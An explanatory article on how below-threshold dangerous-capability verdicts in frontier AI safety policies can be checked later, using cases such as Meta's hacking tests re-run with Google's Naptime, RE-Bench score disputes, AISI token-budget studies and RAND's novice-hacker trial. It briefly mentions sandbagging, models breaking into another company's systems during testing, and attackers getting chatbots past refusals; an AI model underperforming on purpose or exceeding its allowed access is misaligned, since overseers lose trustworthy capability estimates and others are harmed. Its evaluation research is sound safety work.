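# Retrospective checks on below-threshold AI capability verdicts

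## What a below-threshold verdict claims and what would show it was wrong

A below-threshold verdict is a conclusion that an AI model does not reach a stated level of dangerous capability. The model's developer usually issues the verdict, but sometimes an outside evaluator does. Most verdicts concern a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to speed up AI research. They appear in the system card, the report of test results and safety conclusions that a developer publishes with a model. A model below the threshold is released with ordinary safeguards, while one above it needs stronger protection against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

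A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. These policies are voluntary and began to appear in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve developers had published one, and nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described such commitments as "if-then", meaning that the company brings in stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level.

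### The thresholds by name

OpenAI uses two capability levels, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* briefly defines High capability as that which could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as that which could open unprecedented new ones. The policy itself, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

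Anthropic's older policies grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), ASL-2 is the baseline, ASL-3 adds stronger defences against misuse and against theft by non-state attackers, and a model moves up a level when it crosses a capability threshold. Anthropic set no formal threshold for cyberattacks in that policy and promised only ongoing assessment. It substantially rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026 (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*), and the thresholds are worded differently in the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

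| Threshold | A model reaches it if it can... |
|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology | give a novice meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI High, cyber | automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
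| Anthropic CBRN-3 (2025) | significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Anthropic CBRN-4 (2025) | substantially uplift the weapons development of a moderately resourced state programme |
| Anthropic AI R&D-4 (2025) | fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
| Anthropic AI R&D-5 (2025) | dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling |
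| Anthropic CB-1 (2026) | significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential |
| Anthropic CB-2 (2026) | stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop novel weapons of that kind |
| Anthropic automated R&D (2026) | replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or plausibly account for a doubling in the pace of AI progress |

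These definitions may change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework after its models broke into another AI company's systems during testing.

### How people reach a verdict

OpenAI first runs automated tests on every covered model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that staff chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the real threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, receives the results. It can conclude that the model crossed the real threshold or that it did not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack by human experts, a laboratory study or an outside assessment. OpenAI describes the decision as a holistic judgment that also weighs how sound the tests were, and its leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation.

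Anthropic's 2025 policy set out in more detail what a below-threshold case must contain. Staff had to map the likely ways someone could do harm with the model, run tests that gave strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills, and check that its failures weren't caused by a badly built test. They also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get sufficiently useful results, even from a version without safety training, and informally forecast how far results would improve before the next round of testing. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decided. The same two people decide under the July 2026 policy, but Anthropic now writes that it cannot say in highly specific detail beforehand which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold.

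A below-threshold verdict is an argument that somebody accepted, and a later checker can seldom just compare a new score with an old pass mark. The tests are substitutes for the feared event, since no one can safely stage a real epidemic. In 2025, Anthropic considered both of its AI research thresholds ruled out if a model could not do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks.

### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

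A model that completes a task in a test can do that task, but a failure shows only that the model did not complete it under the conditions of that test. Those conditions depend on elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, computing budget or further training. Much of this effort goes into the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop so that it can act.

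Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests establish lower bounds on capability but cannot establish upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation was optimal. Part of their evidence comes from Meta's 2024 hacking tests, on which the same model did far better once other researchers gave it better tools. OpenAI accepts this about its own tests and regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

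Testers observe the best score among the methods they tried, but a below-threshold verdict claims that the score would stay under the threshold with any method open to the people the verdict is about. If the testers tried only some of those methods, their best score can match or fall short of the best score possible with all of them, but can't exceed it. Whoever issues the verdict therefore also assumes that nobody else will get a much higher score from the model.

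Testers can make that assumption safer by working harder than any attacker would. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that if testers are at least as capable as the real users they stand in for, their best result limits what those users could achieve. For instance, a hundred full-time contractors are probably more capable than the lone terrorists they represent. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for human misuse, because testers can work on versions without safety training or train a model specifically for the dangerous task, and attackers may be unable to do either. But they think it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook attack routes or draw out too little of a model's capability.

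The disagreement is thus mostly about how good the testing is, and the answer depends on the attacker. An upper bound on what amateurs could get a model to do is believable, but a bound for a state's hackers is much less so. For a model with public weights, testers would need a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community, and Redwood Research doubts that any developer could find one. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's 2025 answer was to find elicitation methods that overcome sandbagging or else to use a conservative upper estimate.

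### Four details that make a verdict checkable

Someone can check the claim "this model cannot help with cyberattacks" only if they know which weights, tools, budget and user it covers, and for how long.

Developers change weights after testing more often than outsiders may think. Under OpenAI's framework, a model fine-tuned, compressed or distilled from one already judged below High ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that its capability rose significantly. One verdict may therefore cover several sets of weights. Tools and budget also matter, because a claim about a single attempt in a plain chat window is far weaker than a claim about a thousand attempts with the best scaffold available.

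It is easy for a below-threshold verdict to leave vague which users it covers. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's skills, money and equipment to a ladder. A well-equipped laboratory starts with most of the rungs and a novice with few, so the same added rungs can get the laboratory to the goal but leave the novice far below it. Uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have, also depends on those other resources. OpenAI measures High capability in biology against the tools of 2021. A study that compares a model with today's internet, including other chatbots, could find little uplift without showing how much the model adds to the tools of 2021.

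Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a new full assessment once six months of elicitation improvements had accumulated, even if the model had not changed. OpenAI instead reopens a verdict if it lets customers fine-tune the model, releases the model's weights, or adds significant features that make the old report no longer reasonably applicable.

### Evidence that can contradict a verdict

Stronger elicitation is the most direct check because it does not change the model's weights. If the new score reaches the threshold with a method that the verdict covered and the specified user could carry out, the model already had the capability. If the stronger attempt fails, it supports the verdict in proportion to the effort made.

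External testers add independence, even if they use the same methods as the developer. They can find a fault that the developer's staff missed, such as an impossible task, and so invalidate the evidence for a verdict without learning anything about the model. If they had only a few days and a version that refuses dangerous requests, their failure to elicit a capability is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Some verdicts never get an external check. The July 2026 policy requires Anthropic to arrange a full external review only when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the automated R&D threshold, or when the company's oversight trust asks for one.

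When a successor model crosses the threshold, that can refute a forecast, but it proves nothing about what the predecessor could do. Developers who test at intervals rely on seeing weaker warning signs before a dangerous capability appears. Barnett and Thiergart object that the time between the warning signs and the capability may be shorter than the interval between tests, or that there may be no gap at all.

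Reported misuse involves real attackers and real targets, which no test can match, but it is hard to interpret. Investigators have to establish which model the attackers used, what other tools they used, and how much skill they supplied themselves. Misuse can count against the verdict even if the attackers tricked the model past its safeguards, since both companies aim to test capability with refusals removed. A lack of reports is weak evidence that the verdict was right, because safeguards may have stopped attackers whom the model could have helped, and successful attackers have reason to keep quiet.

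### Five outcomes for one invented verdict

Suppose a developer releases a model called Larch in January. The developer's verdict is that, through June, a person with basic technical training cannot use Larch to break into a reasonably defended company network with publicly available tools and at most $500 of computing per attempt. Larch failed on all 40 simulated networks in the developer's test.

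In April an outside team spends several weeks testing Larch with better prompts and a better scaffold, stays within the $500 limit, and gets into none of the networks. The verdict is *upheld*, which is weaker than proved, because the second team's result is also only a lower bound on what Larch can do.

Now suppose the team finds that a configuration error made entry impossible for anyone in 25 of the 40 networks. The verdict is then *unsupported*, meaning that its evidence has failed on re-examination but nobody has shown its conclusion to be false.

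If the team uses a scaffold that was public the previous autumn to get Larch into 15 sound networks for under $500 each, and sees a beginner do the same, the verdict was *wrong when made*. The same model had the capability in January, using means that the verdict should have covered.

A verdict can also be true but out of date. Larch 2 appears in September and breaks into the networks, while the original Larch still cannot. The January verdict is then *overtaken*, and only readers who apply it to Larch 2 are mistaken.

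The last outcome is *unresolved*, which means there is evidence against the verdict but not enough to settle whether it was wrong. In May a hospital reports an intrusion, and investigators find that the attacker used Larch, but they cannot tell from the surviving logs whether the person or the model did the difficult parts.

### Old weights, new scaffold

A harder case arises if a programmer publishes a new scaffold in May and the unchanged January weights break into 15 networks when run inside it. The developer's verdict on Larch covered publicly available tools through June, which includes the new scaffold. The verdict was therefore wrong when made, because the weights already had the capability and someone elicited it within the period the verdict covered. If the verdict had covered only tools that were public in January, the same event would make it overtaken instead.

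Policies differ on whether a verdict covers later improvements. Anthropic's 2025 standard was that a model be unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", and the company included headroom for modification or theft in the months after testing. A verdict under that standard covers ordinary later improvements, though what counts as surprising is open to dispute. OpenAI committed to testing with the best scaffolds then available and to reassessing as techniques change, so its verdicts are closer to dated snapshots. If a developer wrote nothing about later tools, a fair default is to judge the verdict against the tools that were public on its date. Verdicts on open-weight models deserve a stricter reading, because the developer cannot recall the weights when a better scaffold appears.

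### Precaution and false alarms

A developer who cannot make a convincing case that a model is below a threshold can treat it as above the threshold, which is called precautionary classification. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would act as though a model had crossed the threshold if staff could not make the required showing that it had not. Anthropic expected that it might do this for a substantial period with models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

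OpenAI took a similar approach to biology in 2025. It did so again in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company called this a preliminary assessment, not a classification. With more evidence, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold.

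A precautionary classification can also be a false alarm. If the model lacks the capability, the classification is wrong about the model, even though "We cannot rule it out" remains true of the developer's knowledge. The classification also has drawbacks. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and Constantin put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. Filters that stop attackers can also block biologists and network defenders doing legitimate work.

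These errors are rarely discovered, because anyone trying to show that the model lacked the capability faces the lower-bound problem again, and a developer whose safeguards are already running has little reason to pay for the tests. Developers also treat many of the most doubtful models as above the threshold as a precaution, which complicates any count of how often below-threshold verdicts are wrong.

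## Meta's 2024 hacking tests, repeated with better tools

In April 2024, Meta researchers published a set of security tests for language models and concluded that the models available then were unlikely to change how people attack and defend software. Two months later, security researchers at Google gave one of those models better tools and up to 20 attempts at each problem. Its score on one group of tests rose from 0.05 to a perfect 1.00.

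### The tests and Meta's conclusion

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) measured, among other things, how easily a malicious text can hijack a model and how often models refuse harmless requests. One part asked models to exploit a flaw in a small program. Some problems required an input that passed a series of checks, and others required tampering with a database. The rest involved either buffer overflows, in which an input too long for its allotted memory spills into the data next to it, or a wider mix of memory flaws. Software generated most of the programs at random, so that models could not have memorised the answers. It also produced a working solution for each of these, which proved that the problem was solvable.

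Bhatt and colleagues ran these tests on models from the Llama, Code Llama and GPT families, using default settings. They queried every model several times and averaged the scores. A complete solution earned 1.0, and some problems gave partial credit. Most models scored zero on the database problems, though GPT-4 Turbo scored 20%, and most scored zero on the buffer overflows. Models that were better at coding did better, so the researchers expected scores to improve. But they wrote that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

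This verdict was informal. Meta had set no threshold for these tests, some of the models were OpenAI's, and the researchers described the exercise as a demonstration of their tests, without claiming it was a comprehensive survey. They also didn't specify which attacker, tools and budget their conclusion covered.

### What Google's researchers changed

Glazunov and Brand (2024) work at Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown security flaws. They thought Meta had made the problems unrealistically hard. A model received the whole source code of a program and had to reply in a fixed format with only the answer and no reasoning. It could not run the program to check its answer. Human researchers, by contrast, form a guess, try it, and use the result to correct it.

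Since mid-2023 the team had been building a framework called Naptime on five principles. The model can reason at length. It works in an interactive environment where it can correct solutions that almost work. It has some of a human researcher's tools: a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python scripts. Software checks whether a proposed solution works. The model also makes several separate attempts, because the team found that a model seldom explores different ideas well within one attempt. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps.

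Before using Naptime, Glazunov and Brand repeated Meta's tests with Meta's prompt, but ran only the two groups of memory problems. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, which Meta had used, and added Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro. They got similarly low scores, so a change in the models between April and June does not explain the later results with Naptime.

The gain of "up to 20x" is GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer overflows. The ratio is so large because the starting score was close to zero. On the mixed memory problems, the top score roughly tripled, from 0.24 to 0.76. Better elicitation showed that the earlier score was an underestimate, but the 0.76 was too high because some of Meta's test programs had an unintended and much easier solution. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell to 0.55.

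### More attempts or better tools?

Glazunov and Brand also gave models up to 20 attempts with Meta's original prompt, so their results partly separate the effect of repeated attempts from the effect of the tools. The figures for mixed memory flaws come from the corrected problems, and all of them rely on a more sensitive crash detector than Meta's.

| Problems and model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
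|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Mixed memory flaws, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Mixed memory flaws, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
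| Mixed memory flaws, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Mixed memory flaws, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

On the buffer overflow tests, most of GPT-4 Turbo's gain came from Naptime rather than from repeated attempts. Twenty attempts with the old prompt raised its score from 0.02 to 0.20, while one attempt with Naptime reached 0.71. Every success with the old prompt was a partial solution worth half marks, so Glazunov and Brand expected that score to level off around 0.50 however many attempts they allowed.

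On the mixed memory flaws, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose only from 0.26 to 0.32 with either 20 attempts or Naptime alone. Using both raised it to 0.55, whereas adding the two separate gains would give only 0.38. Repeated attempts seem to have helped more once each one had a real chance of finding something new.

The tools did not help every model. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly gained from them on the buffer overflows, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's single-attempt score on the mixed flaws fell from 0.27 to 0.22. Naptime requires a model to chain several tool calls, which the smaller models often failed to do reliably. Adding one sentence to the prompt that plainly told the model to find and exploit a flaw raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on the buffer overflows from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

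Naptime gave models tools, feedback and room to reason all at once, so the scores can't show which of these mattered most.

### Why Meta's verdict was unsupported

The verdict was arguably wrong when it was made. Bhatt and colleagues had written that a model that reliably solved their tests would be a significant breakthrough in exploiting flaws, and GPT-4 Turbo reliably solved the buffer overflow tests when it used Naptime. Glazunov and Brand cite work on step-by-step reasoning and on tools for models published from 2021 onwards, so a tester in April 2024 could have tried similar techniques.

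But Meta's conclusion was about disrupting real attack and defence, and nobody showed that GPT-4 Turbo could do that. The buffer overflows were deliberately basic, and the model still failed on nearly half of the corrected memory problems. Glazunov and Brand thought such tools needed substantial progress before they would matter in a security researcher's daily work. Meta's tests always contain a flaw, and the model is told how its input enters the program, whereas much of the work on a large real program is finding where to look.

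Later evidence strengthened the case against Meta's reasoning but did not settle the matter. By November 2024, Naptime's successor had used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and its developers fixed the flaw before release (Willison, 2024). But Meta had not tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, and expert researchers had built and directed the system. Hasnain, in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, quotes the team's opinion that conventional automated testing designed specifically for SQLite would probably have been at least as effective.

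"Unsupported" is therefore the fairest outcome for the GPT models. Meta's low scores no longer ruled out a serious hacking capability, but the re-run did not show that the models had one. There is even less evidence about Llama 3 and Code Llama. Meta tested them with the same restrictive prompt, and Glazunov and Brand did not retest them, so how much they would have gained from Naptime is unknown.

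### Two disputed scores in AI research

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety claims, cited Meta's tests in a broader criticism of how developers elicit models' capabilities. He argued that tests often underestimate models, because developers sometimes withhold crucial tools or record a failure when a model gives up early or formats an answer wrongly, though real users could fix such problems. He thought Meta's reasoning was wrong but agreed that the model did not have dangerous hacking capabilities. He acknowledged that he had cherry-picked his examples, since companies published too little for a systematic comparison. The examples therefore show that large underestimates happen, but not how often.

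Two of his examples involve RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. A score of 0 matches the starting solution that the model receives, and 1 matches an expert's solution. Stein-Perlman reported that Anthropic had got 0.21 from Claude 3.6 Sonnet on part of RE-Bench, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model on the same part. (Claude 3.6 Sonnet is a nickname for the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

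The primary sources support part of this comparison. Anthropic's system card for the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reported a score of 0.2386 on four modified RE-Bench tasks and described the improvement over the earlier model as very mild and within the noise. Anthropic also warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in infrastructure. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) confirms that METR ran the earlier model on RE-Bench, but the figures of 0.21 and 0.51 rest on Stein-Perlman's account. If they are right, the gap between the two testers' scores was about ten times the gap between the two successive models' scores. Some of the gap between testers may come from the modified tasks rather than from elicitation.

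The stronger result alone would not have overturned Anthropic's verdict. A score of 0.51 is still well below an expert's, and Anthropic relied more directly on software tasks that would take a person two to eight hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 23% of the hard programming problems used as a proxy for those tasks, below the 50% threshold.

The other example comes from Google DeepMind. According to Stein-Perlman, the company first reported a score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on its only AI research test, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, gives the RE-Bench score as 0.73. Stein-Perlman is again the only source here for the original 0.15 and the reason for the change.

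Scoring alone could plausibly explain a jump of that size because RE-Bench results are so uneven. In its original study, METR found that most solutions by AI agents scored close to 0 but that a few were excellent. On one problem, both o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found solutions that beat those of all nine human experts. Because most attempts score poorly, the average can be far below the best of several attempts.

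DeepMind still judged that the model, which scored 0.73, did not reach the critical level for AI research, and it reported crossing an early-warning threshold only in cybersecurity. The AI research verdict may have been correct, since a model can do well on a few defined engineering tasks without being able to speed up research as a whole. But an outsider can't tell from the score how close the model was to the critical level, or what result would have changed the verdict. This was Stein-Perlman's main complaint about the companies' reports.

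### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt. It fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For example, Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. The model reached the required accuracy in 4 of 30 trials, or 13%, below Anthropic's threshold of 20%. With *p* = 4/30, a user who could pick the best of ten attempts would still have a 76% chance of at least one success, though thirty trials give only a rough estimate of *p*.

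This calculation is reasonable because all the trials are of one task. It gives wrong results when *p* is an average over many tasks. GPT-4 Turbo with Naptime solved 32% of the corrected memory problems on the first attempt. With *p* = 0.32 and *n* = 20, the formula predicts more than 99%, but the actual score was 55%.

Applying the formula to the average success rate across tasks overstates the benefit of repetition unless all tasks are equally hard for the model, because each set of repeated attempts is at the same task. If a model solves one task 60% of the time and never solves another, its average is 30%, and the formula predicts a 97% success rate over ten attempts. But the model will almost certainly solve the first task within ten attempts and never solve the second, so its actual success rate will be about 50%. Applying the formula to each task separately and then averaging the results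 avoids this error.

A model that gives nearly the same answer every time gains especially little from repeated attempts. When Glazunov and Brand used Meta's prompt on the buffer overflow tests, the GPT models' answers varied much more than the Gemini models' answers, and only the GPT models gained much from 20 attempts.

Attempts on a real target can also affect each other. A failed intrusion may alert the defenders and make the next attempt harder, but an attacker who learns from it may do better than the formula predicts. Naptime checked every solution automatically, whereas an attacker without a reliable way to tell which answer works might have to try all 20 on the victim.

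### Longer attempts in 2026

The models in these disputes are now several generations old. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, which tallies pass-or-fail results from METR's published runs on the benchmark of the same name, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 0.97. That score is not comparable with the averages above, but it leaves little room for improvement. Elicitation is still a problem, and much of it now concerns how long testers let a model work.

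Testers usually limit this with a budget of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, and the security company Irregular published results from much longer runs in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. AISI gave the example of a model that might score 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or a little over five points per doubling. A developer who stopped at 2 million tokens could issue a below-threshold verdict that a determined user would soon disprove.

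The effect is clearest in simulated networks, where a model must complete a long chain of steps. AISI's network The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. Its results were still improving when it reached the token limit.

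No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. A tester who split 30 million tokens into twelve attempts of 2.5 million would therefore have seen twelve failures. In the formula, *p* is zero for attempts that short, so increasing *n* would not help, and the model would need longer attempts.

Small token budgets also make progress look slower. AISI estimated that current frontier models could complete hacking tasks that take humans about 2 hours, at an 80% success rate, with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks that take about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit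 to compare models over time because, without it, the latest models succeed too often on its tasks for anyone to calculate a time horizon. The limit is sensible for measuring a trend, but results obtained under it would be a poor basis for ruling out a capability.

Some improvements come from a new version of the model rather than a larger budget. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The April version had failed to complete Cooling Tower. Because the weights had changed, the newer results would make a below-threshold verdict on the April version out of date, but they wouldn't show that it had been wrong.

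Extra tokens also help less on some tasks. AISI found that models stopped improving within the usual budget on a set of healthcare questions, and it suspects that larger budgets help most where a model can check its own work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, found that larger budgets raised success on hacking challenges, though unevenly. On investigations of past attacks, agents that used more tokens did not necessarily do better, often because they kept searching after missing the key piece of evidence. The researchers recommend applying a lower limit retrospectively to the same completed runs, which separates the effect of the extra tokens from differences between models.

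Some testers still use tight limits. *RangeFactory* (August 2026) built 1,148 simulated networks and gave each model one run per network and test condition, with at most 300 turns and one hour. It counted running out of budget as a failure. Even with the most helpful information, the best model failed on nearly half of the networks. This failure rate is useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but it doesn't show whether a model was unable to break in or needed another hour.

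Cost is a weak reason to stop a test early when the aim is to find out what an attacker could do. AISI paid about $10 on average for a run of up to 50 million tokens, and never more than $60. A thorough evaluation is expensive because it needs many tasks and repeats, whereas an attacker may need only one success. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Because AISI's own specialists set up the runs, the results don't show what a person without such skills could achieve with the same models. RAND ran tests with novices in 2025 and again in 2026.

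## RAND's 2025 study of novice hackers, repeated in 2026

In late 2025 RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, tested whether AI chatbots helped non-experts carry out cyberattacks. Most of its uplift estimates were statistically insignificant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks. RAND researchers then gave the same challenges to an AI agent running newer models, and the agent solved all of them.

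### The 2025 trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial of 157 people that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. AISI commissioned the trial to find out how AI changes the risk from attackers below expert level. RAND gave half of the participants access to AI and put the other half in control groups without it. Some participants were novices, and others were technical people, a few with some background in security.

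The challenges were capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), in which an attacker proves success by retrieving data hidden on the target. They covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. RAND arranged them into three attack chains, each a sequence of questions that led participants through a whole attack. Participants had eight hours to work on them.

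People in the AI group used chatbots that were current in August 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A chatbot could suggest a command, but the participant still had to run it, make sense of the output and decide what to try next.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were also not statistically significant. The speed figures exclude everyone who failed. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, those who finished with AI were less skilled on average than those who finished without it, and the figures understate how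 much AI sped people up.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning the chatbot gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, without making them much better at the rest of the attack.

Refusals also hindered the people with AI. Half of them had a chatbot refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages. RAND therefore tested the models with their safeguards on, whereas developers try to judge dangerous capability with refusals removed. The same models might have helped more without safeguards.

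### What an insignificant result rules out

A result is statistically insignificant if chance alone could plausibly have produced a difference that large, but AI may still have had an effect. The trial rules out only effects outside the confidence interval, which is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data.

RAND's summary of the trial gives no confidence intervals, but the 95% interval for a statistically insignificant result includes zero. If that interval is roughly symmetric around 18 points, it also includes about 36 points. So if the novices' result on the easiest chain was among the insignificant ones, the trial did not rule out AI getting about 36 more novices in every 100 through that chain.

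The cause is the size of the sample. Suppose that a share *p*₁ of *n*₁ people succeed with AI and a share *p*₀ of *n*₀ people succeed without it. The 95% interval for the uplift is approximately

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*₀]

With 78 people in each group and success rates near 50%, the margin of error is about 16 points. But novices were only part of the sample. If they made up half of it, there were about 39 in each group, and the margin grows to 22 points, so the interval around 18 points would run from −4 to 40. RAND would have needed about 770 novices in each group to reduce the margin to 5 points.

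The comparison between novices and technical participants is even weaker. The estimates for the two groups differ by 13 points, with a margin of error of about 31 points under the same assumptions. RAND accordingly says there is limited evidence that novices gained more.

The results on the harder chains are more informative, because AI can't have caused more successes than the AI group achieved. If none of *n* people succeeds, a common approximation puts the upper limit on their true success rate at 3/*n*. If all 78 people with AI had attempted a hard chain and failed, the limit would be about 4%. Two successes would raise it to about 8%. The trial is therefore good evidence that 2025 chatbots did not enable most people like these to complete the harder attacks in eight hours. A success rate of a few per cent could still matter if thousands of people tried.

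These intervals account only for chance in which people RAND recruited. Even if RAND had recruited ten times as many, the intervals would not indicate what the same people could do with an agent.

### The re-test with Claude Code

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues published the re-test on 25 June 2026 in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. They ran the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Code writes and runs commands itself, reads the output and carries on. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and model usage for the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only to work around processes that had stopped responding.

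RAND had published the first study on 28 May, four weeks earlier. Opus 4.6 had been on sale since February, so the weak results for 2025 chatbots were already a poor guide to the available products when the study came out. Opus 4.6 also cannot have learned any solutions from RAND's report, because the model was released first.

One success shows that an agent can solve a challenge, so the re-test doesn't need a large sample to establish capability. But the re-test doesn't measure how often a novice would succeed. RAND concludes that people without security expertise can now solve all of the challenges if they can install Claude Code. It infers this from how simple the prompts were, since it ran the agent itself and did not repeat the trial with novices. A researcher who knows the challenges may notice more easily than a novice that the agent is stuck.

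At least one real case makes the inference more plausible. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an inexperienced attacker who gave AI agents vague instructions and left most of the technical work to them.

The re-test's time and cost figures also need some caution, because at least one model had a head start. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. They treat this as a danger in its own right, because an agent could do the same on a real system whose owner had only partly cleaned up after an earlier intrusion. Anyone repeating the work should restore each target to its original state before every run.

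### Two of the four cells

The re-test used newer models than the trial, replaced the chatbot with an agent, and had the person supervise the attack instead of carrying it out. The last two changes came together, so they share a column here.

| | Chatbot, with a person doing the work | Agent, with a person supervising |
|---|---|---|
| **Models of August 2025** | RAND's trial: mostly insignificant uplift, and almost nobody completed the harder chains | Not tested on these challenges |
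| **4.6-generation models** | Not tested on these challenges | RAND's re-test: every challenge solved, each in under an hour |

RAND tested only the older model without the agent and the newer model with it. Most of the improvement could have come from the newer model, the agent, or the combination of the two, as when repeated attempts and better tools reinforced each other on Meta's tests.

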